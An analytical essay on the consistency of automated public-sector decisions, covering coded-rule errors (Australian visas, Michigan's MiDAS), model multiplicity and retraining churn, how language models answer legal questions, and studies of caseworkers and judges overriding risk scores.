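In Mr D's case, the rule disappeared when somebody entered a tribunal's decision in a database. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *What if the computer is wrong?* (2025) describes a man it calls Mr D, who was living in Australia with his wife and two children and had applied for a protection visa. The Department of Home Affairs refused the visa, and Mr D went to a tribunal. One division of the tribunal set the refusal aside and told the department to reconsider. Three months later, another division, which dealt with his family, said it had no jurisdiction over Mr D because the first division had already decided his case.

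Staff recorded that the second division had no jurisdiction, but not why. Under the regulations, a temporary visa like Mr D's ends if the holder's application to the tribunal was not made lawfully. The new entry caused the software to cancel his visa in October 2023, although his application had been lawful and had succeeded. "No jurisdiction" also applied to both his children, for other reasons. The older had become an Australian citizen, and the younger had been born after the original visa application. None of these cases can be distinguished from an unlawful application if only the outcome is recorded.

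Mr D's lawyer sent the department the tribunal's decision and asked for a new visa. The department told Mr D to apply again, then rejected his next two applications. The first rejection wrongly said that he had no valid application awaiting a decision. The second relied on the cancellation, which nobody had checked. He and his wife explained that his employer had suspended him and that the family had no income. When he complained, the department said that a decision could not be reviewed once made, and that he should not keep complaining. It granted his third application after the family had been without income for more than two months.

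People handled at least part of this correspondence and had the document that showed the mistake, but they treated the database entry as settled. Mr D needed someone to read the tribunal's reasons, not an exception to any rule, so a hardship clause would not have helped.

### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency began using MiDAS, a system that compared people's benefit claims with employers' reports. Under state law, a false statement was fraud only if the claimant made it intentionally. A mismatch does not show intent and often has an innocent cause. PBS's *How algorithms to root out welfare fraud often punish the poor* puts improper payments in American unemployment insurance at 10.6% for 2019, but this includes all kinds of error, and estimates of deliberate fraud are much lower.

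When MiDAS found a mismatch, it sent the person a questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer had reason to check. If no answer came within ten days, the software recorded a finding of fraud. Sometimes the software itself created the mismatch by spreading a person's earnings evenly over a three-month period, much as Robodebt spread them over a year. The agency could demand the benefits back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, plus interest, and take the money from wages and tax refunds.

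According to Robert Charette's 2018 article in *IEEE Spectrum*, the agency reviewed its decisions from these years and found that 85% of the 40,195 fraud findings the software had made alone were wrong. Employees had played some part in another 22,589, and even among these, 44% were wrong. The two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, so the gap does not measure how much the employees helped. Michigan stopped making fully automatic fraud findings in 2015 and agreed in 2022 to pay $20 million to settle a lawsuit.

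### Which teacher goes where?

Italy's education ministry used an algorithm to assign thousands of teachers to posts after a school reform in 2015. The law set out a ranking and let teachers state which provinces they preferred. Some teachers were sent far from home, while colleagues with lower scores got posts in the places they had asked for. The teachers sent far away could not find out why, and went to court.

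An allocation like this depends on the order in which the program considers the teachers. Suppose the teachers ranked 10th and 50th both want the last post in Naples. If the program works straight down the ranking, the teacher ranked 10th gets it. If it places one group of recruits before moving on to the next, the teacher ranked 50th may get it if they are in the earlier group. Either program would apply one fixed procedure to everybody, but choosing between them is a policy decision. In Italy, the people affected could not see who had made that decision or whether the law allowed it.

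The Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, ruled for the teachers in April 2019. It saw advantages in automating large routine procedures, because software is fast and leaves no room for an official's negligence or malice. But it treated the algorithm as a legal rule in mathematical form. The public therefore had to be able to learn who had written it, which data it used and what priorities it followed, and judges had to be able to review all of this. The ministry had failed to provide that information, so the court did not need to identify a line of code that broke the law.

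Ferrari Zumbini reports in *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process* that Italian courts now treat such algorithms as administrative acts or documents, which brings them under the ordinary law on access to official records. In September 2025 Spain's Supreme Court gave the non-profit Civio access to the source code of software that decides who can receive a social subsidy. Ferrari Zumbini points out that source code alone may not be enough, because most people cannot read it. A teacher, for example, needs to know in plain words which preference comes first.

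### Treating everyone alike under the wrong rule

The Colorado software turned down a pregnant woman for not being in an approved facility, and it would have given any other woman with the same entries on her file the same answer. The Australian software cancelled payments for everyone who had a third failure and no reasonable excuse. Both systems were consistent between applicants and over time, but departed from the law in every case that the faulty rule covered. In Australia, consistency over time was the problem, because the software kept applying the old rule after the law changed.

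An applicant will have trouble noticing this kind of error. If the home-help council's code sets the threshold at 65, anyone else with 62 points whom Mr Brook asks will also have been refused. A manager who looks for unusual decisions will not find any. To find the error, somebody has to compare the results with the statute, as the outside lawyers in Australia happened to do.

Uniform errors are at least easier to trace than the scattered errors of human officials. Once someone finds the faulty rule, the agency can search its records for everyone affected, as the Australian employment department did. Nobody could list the asylum seekers who would have succeeded before a different judge.

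A caseworker with the power to override the software could also help some people sooner. Not every system allows this, and Australia later took that power from its aged-care assessors. But if a caseworker spots the mistake and awards Mr Brook the grant, the software will still refuse other applicants with 62 points whose caseworkers don't notice it, so people with the same score will get different results. To apply the rule correctly and treat applicants equally again, the council has to correct the code and reopen the earlier refusals.

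## Can a trained model or a language model follow a rule consistently?

The home-help council can correct a mistyped threshold because a person wrote it. If the council instead trained a model on its old files, nobody would have written the part that turns an applicant's answers into a score. The model might still give identical files identical results for years. But consistency means treating people alike in the respects a rule specifies, and it isn't obvious that a trained model has a rule.

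### A fitted pattern and a threshold

Suppose the council has 20,000 old forms, each scored by an assessor. The training software starts with a formula that gives every answer a weight. It calculates a score for each form, adjusts the weights to bring its scores closer to the assessors' scores, and repeats this many times. By the end, needing help with washing might add 7.3 points and living alone 2.1. Those weights fit the old forms, but nobody at the council decided that washing should count more than three times as much as living alone.

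An ex-ante rule has to be fixed and knowable before a case arises. The fitted pattern is fixed until somebody retrains the model. Mr Brook can read in advance that he needs 60 points, but he can no longer add up his points from the form. If the council published the weights, he could check his score, because the formula is simple. In a more complicated model, the effect of one answer depends on dozens of others. An online calculator for such a model would give him a score, but no rule that he could compare with the statute.

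People still choose the threshold, and that choice can matter as much as the model. *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling* (2021) examined models that predict which German job seekers will become long-term unemployed. An employment agency could give extra support to people with the lowest predicted chance of finding work, or to those with a middling chance. With the same model, women could be more likely than men to get support under the first policy and less likely under the second.

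### Equally accurate models can disagree about people

The council could easily have ended up with a different model. Training usually involves some chance, such as the order in which the software processes the files, and some choices, such as whether to include an applicant's age. Computer scientists call it model multiplicity when several models are about equally accurate overall but give some individuals different results. Creel and Hellman's proposal to choose at random between hiring models relies on model multiplicity.

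Two models making the same yes/no decisions can disagree no more often than their two error rates added together. If each model gets 100 of the same 1,000 applicants wrong, they disagree about an applicant only when exactly one of them is wrong. They therefore never disagree if they make the same 100 mistakes, and disagree about 200 applicants, or 20%, if their mistakes fall on entirely different people. If the mistakes were independent, the models would share about ten of them and disagree about 180 applicants. A neighbouring council with an equally accurate model might therefore have paid Mr Brook when his own council refused him.

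In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019), Charles Marx, Flavio Calmon and Berk Ustun measured how often models of similar accuracy disagree, using data on Florida defendants to predict who would be arrested again. They compared their most accurate model with others whose error rates were within one percentage point of its own. Switching to one of these other models changed up to 17% of the predictions, and 44% of people received a different prediction from at least one of them. The researchers searched for the models that disagreed most with the original, so two ordinary development teams might well produce models that disagree less.

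The uncertainty can also affect some groups more than others. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) looked at predicted risks of rearrest instead of yes/no answers. The choice between near-equal models notably changed the risk scores of 39% of African Americans, 49% of white people and 98% of Hispanic people. One possible reason is that the models had fewer Hispanic people to learn from. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) notes that disagreement between models is also greatest near the threshold, so it is more likely to affect Mr Brook, on 62 points, than somebody on 95.

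Singh and Castillo (2026) report a more reassuring result in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*. They built several models of prisoners' risk of reoffending and found that similarly accurate ones agreed far more often than the worst case allows. Where the models disagree, they suggest using the lowest risk that any of them predicts for the prisoner. The council could similarly pay anyone to whom at least one model gives 60 points. This would protect applicants from an unlucky choice of model, but it would cost more with every model the council added.

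Even rare disagreements between models are hard to justify to the people they affect. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), a study of medical models, found that some patients' predictions depended on the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. A doctor could not give such a patient a medical reason for the result.

Disagreement can also help developers find mistakes. If two models give very different predictions for a large group of people, later outcomes for that group will show that at least one model is wrong about it on average. Developers can correct that model and look for the next such group. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) describes Aaron Roth and Alexander Tolbert's procedure for doing this. Each correction can only improve accuracy, and the two models end up approximately agreeing about almost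 everyone. But the procedure needs recorded outcomes, such as rearrests, and no later event shows whether Mr Brook deserved 62 points. The council could only check the models against more scores from assessors, who may disagree among themselves.

An auditor can at least find the people whose results could easily change. To compute one measure in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026), the auditor creates many slightly altered versions of a person's data and counts how often competing models' predictions differ from the original prediction. The council could send applicants with a high count to a caseworker.

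### What retraining does to people whose facts have not changed

Offices retrain models because circumstances change and old files become a poor guide. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (Watson-Daniels, Calmon and colleagues, 2024) examines a side effect called predictive churn, in which an update that improves a model overall can still reverse its predictions for some people.

Suppose retraining raises the accuracy of the council's model from 90% to 92%. Among 1,000 applicants, wrong results fall from 100 to 80. The new model might do this by correcting 50 old mistakes and making 30 new ones, so 80 people would get a different result although nothing in their own lives had changed. For 30 of them, a right result would become a wrong one, which *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction* (2023) calls a negative flip.

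Mrs Allen could be one of the 30 when her grant comes up for renewal. If she asked what had changed, the council would have to tell her that other people's files had. A council that raised its threshold from 60 to 65 would have to announce the new policy, and she could argue about whether it was fair to people who had relied on the old one. Retraining can have the same effect on her without anyone deciding to change the policy.

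The council could avoid churn by never updating the model, but the model would then keep applying a pattern from years ago. Developers can also train the new model to stay close to the old one's predictions, but it then learns less from new data. Watson-Daniels and colleagues suggest that multiplicity can also help estimate churn before an update. The next model will probably resemble one of today's near-equal alternatives, so comparing those alternatives gives an estimate of how many results the update will reverse. The council could then review the affected grants before stopping any payments.

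### The same legal question twenty times

A language model's answer can change when an office asks the same question again, when somebody rewords the question, or when the supplier replaces the model. The first of these is the most surprising to people used to ordinary software. A language model writes by calculating how likely each possible next piece of text is and then choosing one. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the software should always choose the most likely option, so the same question should always get the same answer.

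Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, tested whether language models give the same answer when asked the same legal question repeatedly. They took 500 cases in which American federal appeal judges had split two to one, and used a language model to condense each into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side, with the names changed. They then asked three models who should win each case, repeating each question 20 times at temperature zero. They called a model unstable on a question if it did not pick the same winner every time. Claude 3.5 was unstable on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%.

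These percentages overstate how often an answer would change, because a question counted as unstable if even one of its 20 answers differed. For GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, many of the unstable questions had close to full agreement. Experienced judges had also disagreed about every one of these cases. A legal expert who read pairs of opposite answers from the same model found no unsound analysis in any of them. The answers gave the arguments different weight, as a human official might on different days. Still, a losing party would be unlikely to accept that the result might have been different if the model had been run again.

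Blair-Stanek and Van Durme could not establish the cause, because the companies keep the models' workings secret. One possibility is rounding. Suppliers spread the work over many processors, which may add the same numbers in a different order and get slightly different totals. When two continuations are almost equally likely, that difference can change which one the software picks, and therefore the rest of the answer. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme also tried o1, an OpenAI model that works through a problem at length before answering. It was unstable on 14 of 50 questions, although OpenAI had fixed its temperature at 1, which should have made it vary more.

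### Stated rules, precedent and sympathy

Newer models have been much more consistent on questions where the law points to one answer. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) repeated an experiment that Daniel Klerman and Holger Spamann ran with 61 American federal judges. In the invented case, a passenger is badly hurt in a car accident and a court values her pain and suffering at $750,000. Kansas law caps such damages at $250,000 and Nebraska law has no cap, so the judge has to decide which state's law applies.

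Klerman and Spamann created eight versions of the case by varying the court, the place of the accident, and whether the passenger or the driver was more sympathetic, for example a paramedic instead of a drug dealer. Half of the versions took place in a Wyoming court, which follows a rule that the law of the state where the accident happened applies. The others took place in South Dakota, which has a standard that the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case applies. Klerman and Spamann took this to mean the state where both people lived. Posner and Saran gave GPT-5 each version 25 times, and it chose the expected law in all 200 runs.

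| Decision-maker | Decisions that followed the expected law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Federal judges | 52% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

The judges' 52% score may make them look more careless than they were. They had 50 minutes for the task, and Posner and Saran doubt that South Dakota's standard permits only one answer. The judges also seem to have disliked the cap. They applied it in 31% of cases, although the expected law required it in 46%. Some probably thought it unjust to deny a disfigured woman two-thirds of her damages, and the vaguer standard gave them more room to avoid the cap. Neither the judges nor any of the models favoured the more sympathetic party to a statistically significant degree.

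GPT-4.1 was right half the time because it applied the law of the state where both people lived in every case. That was correct in the South Dakota cases, but the Wyoming rule required the law of the place of the accident. GPT-4.1 was as consistent as GPT-5, but it did not apply the Wyoming rule that Posner and Saran had supplied. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 after GPT-4o and before GPT-5, so an office that always used the newest of these models would have gone from 90% correct decisions to 50% and then to 100%, with no change in the law or in its instructions.

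A change of supplier can matter even more where the law leaves a choice. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* reports an experiment that collected 158,388 pieces of advice from five systems. The researchers asked whether someone should break a contract when a more profitable offer came along and the other party would get full compensation. In the basic version, GPT-5 recommended breaking it every time and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9% of the time. Each model gave nearly the same answer every time, so an office that repeatedly asked only one of them would have had little reason to suspect that the answer depended on the supplier.

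Posner and Saran cite experiments by Jonathan Choi and by Brandon Waldon and colleagues in which small changes in wording markedly altered models' answers to legal questions. In their own limited test of this, Posner and Saran told GPT-5 that it was taking part in an experiment and instructed it to consider sympathy directly, and it still followed the expected law every time.

In *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026), telling GPT-4o to consider sympathy changed how it treated precedent. GPT-4o decided a war-crimes appeal that 31 federal judges and 91 law students had also decided. The defendant was either sympathetic, having worked for reconciliation after the war, or unsympathetic, having mocked the tribunal. The precedent supported either upholding or reversing his conviction. When precedent supported upholding the sympathetic defendant's conviction, GPT-4o upheld it in all 25 runs. About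 nine in ten students also upheld it, but only about four in ten judges did. Posner and Saran then told GPT-4o that sympathy influences real judges and that it should take sympathy into account. The defendant's character still made no significant difference, but GPT-4o's strong tendency to follow precedent disappeared.

Tax questions are closer to benefits work, because both involve many linked conditions. Posner and Saran cite a 2024 test by John Nay and colleagues in which the best model correctly answered roughly 70% of multiple-choice questions on the American tax code and roughly 90% of those on the Treasury's regulations. The models tested are now several generations old, so the scores are little guide to the performance of what a council could buy today.

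To apply a hardship clause, an official has to know the rule and also recognise when its result is too harsh. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals in six experiments comprising about 50,000 decisions. The models' decisions varied far less than the humans' did. But when told to follow the law, the models largely ignored justice, and when told to decide by justice, they disregarded the legal rules, whereas the humans balanced the two. If the council used one of these models to apply a hardship clause, Mrs Carter's result might depend mostly on which instruction its staff had written.

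### Does the rule of law require written-out rules?

Markku Suksi, a Finnish legal scholar, argued in 2020 that when no official takes part in a decision, only a coded-rule system is compatible with the rule of law. His main reason is that a trained model predicts from earlier decisions, whereas an authority must base each decision on the statute. Even if a model accurately predicts that assessors would have refused Mrs Carter, that prediction is not a legal ground for refusing her.

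Suksi also notes that programmers can put an amended rule into a coded system on the day it takes effect, but a model trained on past decisions has only examples from under the old law and needs enough new ones to outweigh them. He doubts that authorities can properly explain a trained model's results or build procedural duties into it, such as the duty to hear the applicant. He would ban such models from making decisions alone until someone solves these problems, but is more open to models that support an official. French and Finnish law also limit learning systems.

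Coded systems can also miss an amendment. The Australian agencies went on cancelling benefits for two years after "must" became "may" in the law. Suksi accepts that his argument assumes good maintenance. But once the agencies understood their mistake, they knew which step to change. With a trained model, they would have had to retrain it on decisions that officials had made under the amended law, then check that it had learned the difference.

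Defenders of trained models reply that a model stops varying once its owner stops changing it. This is true of a model like Allegheny County's, which multiplies recorded facts by fixed weights. It is less certain for a language model on a supplier's servers, as Blair-Stanek and Van Durme found, though an authority could remove some causes of variation by running a fixed version on its own machines. An unchanged model can therefore give the same result to people with identical files. This answers the objection about inconsistency, but Suksi objects that the pattern the model applies has no legal authority, even if the software applies it consistently.

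Human officials also vary, often more than models do, as the asylum judges in Miami did. A single model would at least have kept the outcome there from depending on which judge heard the case. Posner still prefers a person for the closest cases. In a lecture reported in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he said that when a case could go either way, a person should "flip the coin so we can argue about it". He doubts that the reasons a model gives are what produced its decision. The same doubt applies to judges, since those in the war-crimes experiment never mentioned sympathy in their written reasons.

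The most direct answer to Suksi comes from language models that receive the rule as text. GPT-5 followed the Wyoming rule from the papers it was given, without any training on earlier Wyoming decisions by the office using it. The Kansas Supreme Court struck down the state's damages cap in 2019, but the case materials predated that ruling, and GPT-5 relied on them and answered yes whenever Posner and Saran asked whether Kansas had a cap. Amending the rule for such a model means amending the text, much as with a coded system. GPT-4.1 is a counterexample, because a pattern from its training apparently outweighed the rule it had received. An authority cannot tell from a supplier's description whether the next version will follow a supplied rule, so it would have to test each version on cases with known answers before using it.

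The home-help council doesn't need a language model to compare 62 with 60, because one line of code does that the same way every time. But it might want a model to read a doctor's letter about Mrs Carter's seizures and decide whether they mean she cannot wash safely. The code would still apply the threshold consistently, but her score might change from one reading of the letter to the next. The council could have the model read each letter several times and pass it to a caseworker if the answers differed. This would catch inconsistent readings, but not a mistake the model made every time.

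## Do caseworkers and judges override the right cases?

Sending a doctor's letter to a caseworker helps Mrs Carter only if the caseworker assesses it more accurately than the model did. The case for letting officials override software depends on whether their overrides correct mistakes more often than they do harm, and on whether officials treat similar people alike.

Researchers can seldom check directly whether caseworkers and judges override the right cases, because case files record what an official decided but not what the right decision would have been. Much of the best evidence comes from places where a software fault or the random assignment of cases gave researchers something to compare the decisions with.

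### When the score on the screen is wrong

In August 2016, Allegheny County began showing its child-welfare risk score, which runs from 1 to 20, to the hotline workers who decide which reports the county should investigate. If a child's score for the risk of removal from home reached 18, the screen labelled the investigation mandatory, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to drop the report.

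The displayed scores were sometimes wrong because some database queries returned zero instead of a higher number, so a family with several earlier reports could appear to have none. Staff did not know about the errors. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores workers saw with corrected scores for 11,802 reports in which the workers had a choice.

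When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, workers pursued almost 60% of the reports that should have scored higher, but only about 30% of the others. After visiting the families, the county took on more than half of the cases whose displayed scores were too low, compared with 15% of the rest. Many of the workers' departures from the score therefore seem to have corrected errors. However, county employees also decided which cases to take on, so those decisions aren't an independent record of harm.

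Workers were less successful when the score was too high. They pursued 66% of all reports that the screen labelled mandatory, and still pursued 57% of those labelled by mistake.

The workers may never have noticed that anything was wrong. They could open the county's records, which still held the correct facts, and anyone who read the file and gave the score little weight would have produced much the same pattern. Reading the file is a safeguard, but it depends on staff having the file and enough time. The corrected score is also only a prediction, so a worker's decision about a child may still be wrong even if it agrees with that score.

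De-Arteaga and colleagues thought that learning the job without the score might have helped the workers. Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, tested this by comparing 11 experienced workers with 16 who had started after the score was introduced and 49 temporary staff. They controlled for the allegations, the family and the supervisor. Workers were about 12 percentage points more likely to pursue a report when its displayed score was too low, and about 4 points less likely when it was too high. The experienced workers were no better than the others at compensating for the wrong scores.

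Experience did affect how workers responded to the score. One extra point raised the chance of an investigation by about 0.8 percentage points with an experienced worker and 1.1 with a newer one. Experienced workers also investigated more families at every displayed score, so a family's chance of being investigated still depended partly on who answered the phone. Supervisors said they sometimes gave complex cases to experienced staff, which may explain some of this difference, though average scores were similar across the groups.

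Something similar happened in Maryland's courts, where officials miscalculated some recommended sentences. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research on these mistakes by Shawn Bushway, Emily Owens and Anne Piehl. For violent offences, judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly low but discount those that were mistakenly high. They leaned towards leniency, whereas the Allegheny workers had leaned towards investigating. In both places, officials corrected mistakes much less readily when those mistakes went in the direction they already favoured.

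### Bail judges compared with an algorithm

The Allegheny fault shows how officials cope with bad data, while research on bail can show whether their overrides improve on an algorithm that is working normally. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies a large mid-Atlantic US city where an algorithm predicts whether a defendant will miss court or be arrested again before trial, and recommends release or detention. Judges often overrode it. The law there allows them to consider only facts that bear on this risk, so researchers have an unusually clear standard for whether a decision was right.

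Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 14 of the 80 miss court or are arrested. The algorithm would have released the 80 with the lowest risk scores. If only 12 of those would have missed court or been arrested, the judge's overrides did harm. Comparing both at 80 releases keeps a judge from looking worse simply for being more lenient.

But the judge detained some of the 80 defendants the algorithm chose, and nobody can observe what those defendants would have done if released. Because the city assigned judges to cases more or less at random, Angelova and colleagues could estimate this from similar defendants who came before more lenient judges.

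On average, overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of about 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges could have done better by choosing at random whom to override. The estimates depend on extrapolating from lenient judges, but other methods of extrapolation gave similar results, as did narrower definitions of misconduct and separate analyses by race, age and charge.

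The stronger and weaker judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics. They differed in how they used information the algorithm did not have. In a survey, the stronger judges gave more importance to mental health, substance abuse and a defendant's finances, while the weaker ones gave more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address. After hearing a case in which a released defendant had been arrested for serious violence, they detained more people whose own recorded risk was low, with no detectable gain in safety.

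A court would have trouble identifying the stronger judges in advance. Their politics and years of experience were similar to those of the other judges, though they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The stronger judges show that a person can make good use of a missing fact, which is what Mrs Carter needs from her caseworker. The average result suggests she would be lucky to get such a caseworker. Angelova and colleagues cite similarly discouraging research on doctors who depart from treatment guidelines and on hiring managers who often override a test.

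### When the official has a different aim

Virginia introduced risk scores to help judges decide sentences for felonies. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges responded to the scores, but the scheme did not detectably improve public safety or reduce imprisonment. They attribute this to judges systematically departing from the recommendations, apparently because they were considering more than risk.

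One of those aims was leniency towards young defendants. Young people are more likely to reoffend, so youth raises a risk score, but courts have long treated it as a reason for mercy because they consider young people less to blame. Someone who cares only about reoffending would call these overrides harmful, while a judge who thinks the sentence should reflect blame would call them corrective and would probably have made the same choice before the scores existed.

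In the 2019 version of their paper, Stevenson and Doleac reported that high scores led to longer sentences and low scores to shorter ones, but that judges seemed to use the scores less over time. In a brief on Virginia and Kentucky, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) wrote that judges varied widely in how closely they followed the recommendations, so two defendants with the same score could benefit from it to very different degrees.

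The same difficulty affects the evidence on accuracy in Allegheny County. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared workers' decisions with a hypothetical policy of investigating every family that scored 15 or more. The policy would have been right about 51.0% of children, while the workers, who could see the score, were right about 46.5%. A decision to investigate counted as right if the county later removed the child or received another report about the child soon afterwards, and a decision not to investigate counted as right if neither happened.

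Interviews with 13 of the workers showed that they wanted to know whether a child was safe now, for example whether there was food in the fridge, and weren't trying to predict those events. One report, about a family that had used behavioural-health services more than 50 times, had the top score of 20. The caseworker saw no point in investigating because the child was already in custody.

A decision can also change the outcome researchers use to judge it. Only the county can remove a child from home, and it is less likely to do so if it has never investigated. If a worker rejects a high score and the child is not removed, the worker will look right in the record, whatever happened at home.

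### Do overrides treat groups alike?

Cheng and colleagues focused mainly on race. They compared the shares of Black and white children whom the county investigated with the shares their imagined policy would have selected.

| Who decided | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, before the score | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 |
| The score alone, with a threshold of 15 | 71% | 51% | 20 |
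| Workers with the score | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9 |

The workers disagreed with the imagined policy about more than a third of the children in each group. For 22.3% of Black children and 17.6% of white children, the policy would have required an investigation but the workers did not investigate. For 13.1% of Black children and about 19.5% of white children (the second figure is inferred from the study's totals), the workers investigated when the policy would not have required it. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeated the analysis with updated data from the county, and the main findings held.

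These figures are weaker evidence for overrides than they may seem. No county used the imagined policy, and its threshold of 15 produced the second-largest racial gap of any threshold between 10 and 20. Cheng and colleagues chose 15 because the screen labelled scores from 15 upwards as high risk, and because it would have led to roughly as many investigations as the workers carried out. But the workers' gap was smaller than the policy's at every threshold the researchers tried.

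A smaller gap also isn't necessarily fairer, because if more children in one group are in danger, equal rates of investigation could leave some of them without help. Cheng and colleagues accept this, and could not separate justified differences from unjustified ones. They also could not tell whether the score caused the gap to fall slightly after 2016, because the county introduced the score everywhere at once while other policies were changing.

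Cheng and Chouldechova found no significant link between race and the workers' decisions once they allowed for the software fault and the details of each report. The fault had overstated white children's scores more often than Black children's, so workers who discounted the overstated scores would have seemed harsher towards Black children with the same displayed score. But this result can't rule out bias in the reports, since teachers and neighbours may report some families more readily than others.

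Five caseworkers told Cheng and colleagues that they considered how racial bias might have affected a report, while two caseworkers and three supervisors said they did not look at race. Both approaches are defensible. But because caseworkers differ, even overrides that reduce a gap between groups can treat similar families differently, and a family has no way of knowing which approach its caseworker follows.

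A randomised trial gives firmer evidence on how a score affects officials' decisions. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) found that giving child-protection workers access to a score reduced racial disparities in investigations of low-risk children. They suggest that a low score may have led workers to compare a Black child with other low-risk children instead of relying on a stereotype. According to Haim and Vaithianathan, the trial also found fewer injuries in hospital records.

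In this trial, Grimon and Mills compared workers who had a score with workers who did not, and found smaller disparities among those who had one. In Allegheny County, Cheng and colleagues compared workers who had a score with the score alone, and found that the workers reduced disparities by departing from it. These findings are compatible, because an official and a model may each correct some of the other's faults.

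Kentucky's bail judges had the opposite effect. The state calculates a defendant's risk score by adding points for things like earlier failures to appear in court. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges decisions about bail*, from March 2011 a score of up to 5 points was low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. From June 2011, a new policy recommended that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail.

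The economist Alex Albright found in a 2019 paper that racial disparities then grew among the defendants who were supposed to benefit. As Cheng and Chouldechova summarise the paper, judges overrode the lenient recommendation more often for Black defendants at moderate risk than for similar white defendants. Judges in counties with a larger white population also followed it more readily. This could widen the gap across the state even if every judge treated Black and white defendants alike, because Black defendants would more often come before judges who followed the recommendation less readily.

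### Following advice that fits a stereotype

Officials can also discriminate through selective adherence, which means following automated advice when it fits their existing views or a stereotype and rejecting it otherwise. The outcome may then be biased even if the advice is equally good for everyone.

In "Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making" (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested in the Netherlands whether people follow an algorithm's advice more readily than a human expert's. They asked participants which teacher's contract a school should not renew, and gave them a prediction of the teachers' performance that conflicted with other evidence. They told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. In a first experiment with 605 people, the algorithm's advice was no more persuasive than the expert's,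 so they found no sign of automation bias in this sense.

A second experiment, with 904 people, varied the teachers' ethnic background. Participants followed a negative prediction more often when it concerned a teacher from an ethnic minority. They did so whether the advice came from software or a person, which suggests that the problem was how people use advice in general.

The third experiment used 1,345 civil servants, who are closer to the people a council would employ. They showed neither automation bias nor selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran it soon after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents, many from immigrant families, of childcare-benefit fraud. They think the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. They may be right, but the result could also mean that civil servants behave better than the public in such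 tests. In all three experiments, the participants' jobs didn't depend on their answers.

Judges have shown a similar pattern with social class. Cheng and Chouldechova cite an experiment by Jennifer Skeem and colleagues in which seeing a risk assessment led judges to give harsher sentences to relatively poor defendants, but not to affluent ones.

### Officials who hardly ever disagree

In 2014 Poland's job centres began using software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, based on their records and interview answers. The profile determined what help they could receive, and people in the third profile could get very little. Counsellors could change the result, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights organisation, reported in 2015 that they did so in 0.58% of cases. Accounts of the scheme mention lack of time, fear of trouble with supervisors and a belief that the computer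 was objective as reasons they rarely did.

A rate that low strongly suggests that the human check did little, but it doesn't prove automation bias. Counsellors would have been right to accept nearly every profile if nearly all of them were accurate, and nobody has a separate record of which ones were. The rate also excludes cases where a counsellor got a different profile by entering a different answer. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled in 2018 that the scheme lacked a proper basis in statute, and the government abolished it in 2019.

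Psychologists have found the clearest cases of automation bias in aircraft cockpits. De-Arteaga and colleagues separate errors of omission, where people miss a problem because the system did not flag it, from errors of commission, where they act on a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it. In the research they review, time pressure and complicated tasks seem to make both errors more likely, and having to answer to other people seems to make them less likely. They also review research on the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, where people stop using an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even though it still predicts better than they do. Algorithm aversion tends to appear when people forecast human behaviour, which is what risk scores do.

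### Scores that hardly ever change a decision

Caseworkers in Douglas County, Colorado, rarely changed their minds because of the software. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of 41 meetings in which teams discussed 207 reports of possible abuse or neglect, in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* The county had randomly chosen which teams could see a score, again from 1 to 20, for the risk that the county would remove the child within two years. Those teams discussed each report before opening the score.

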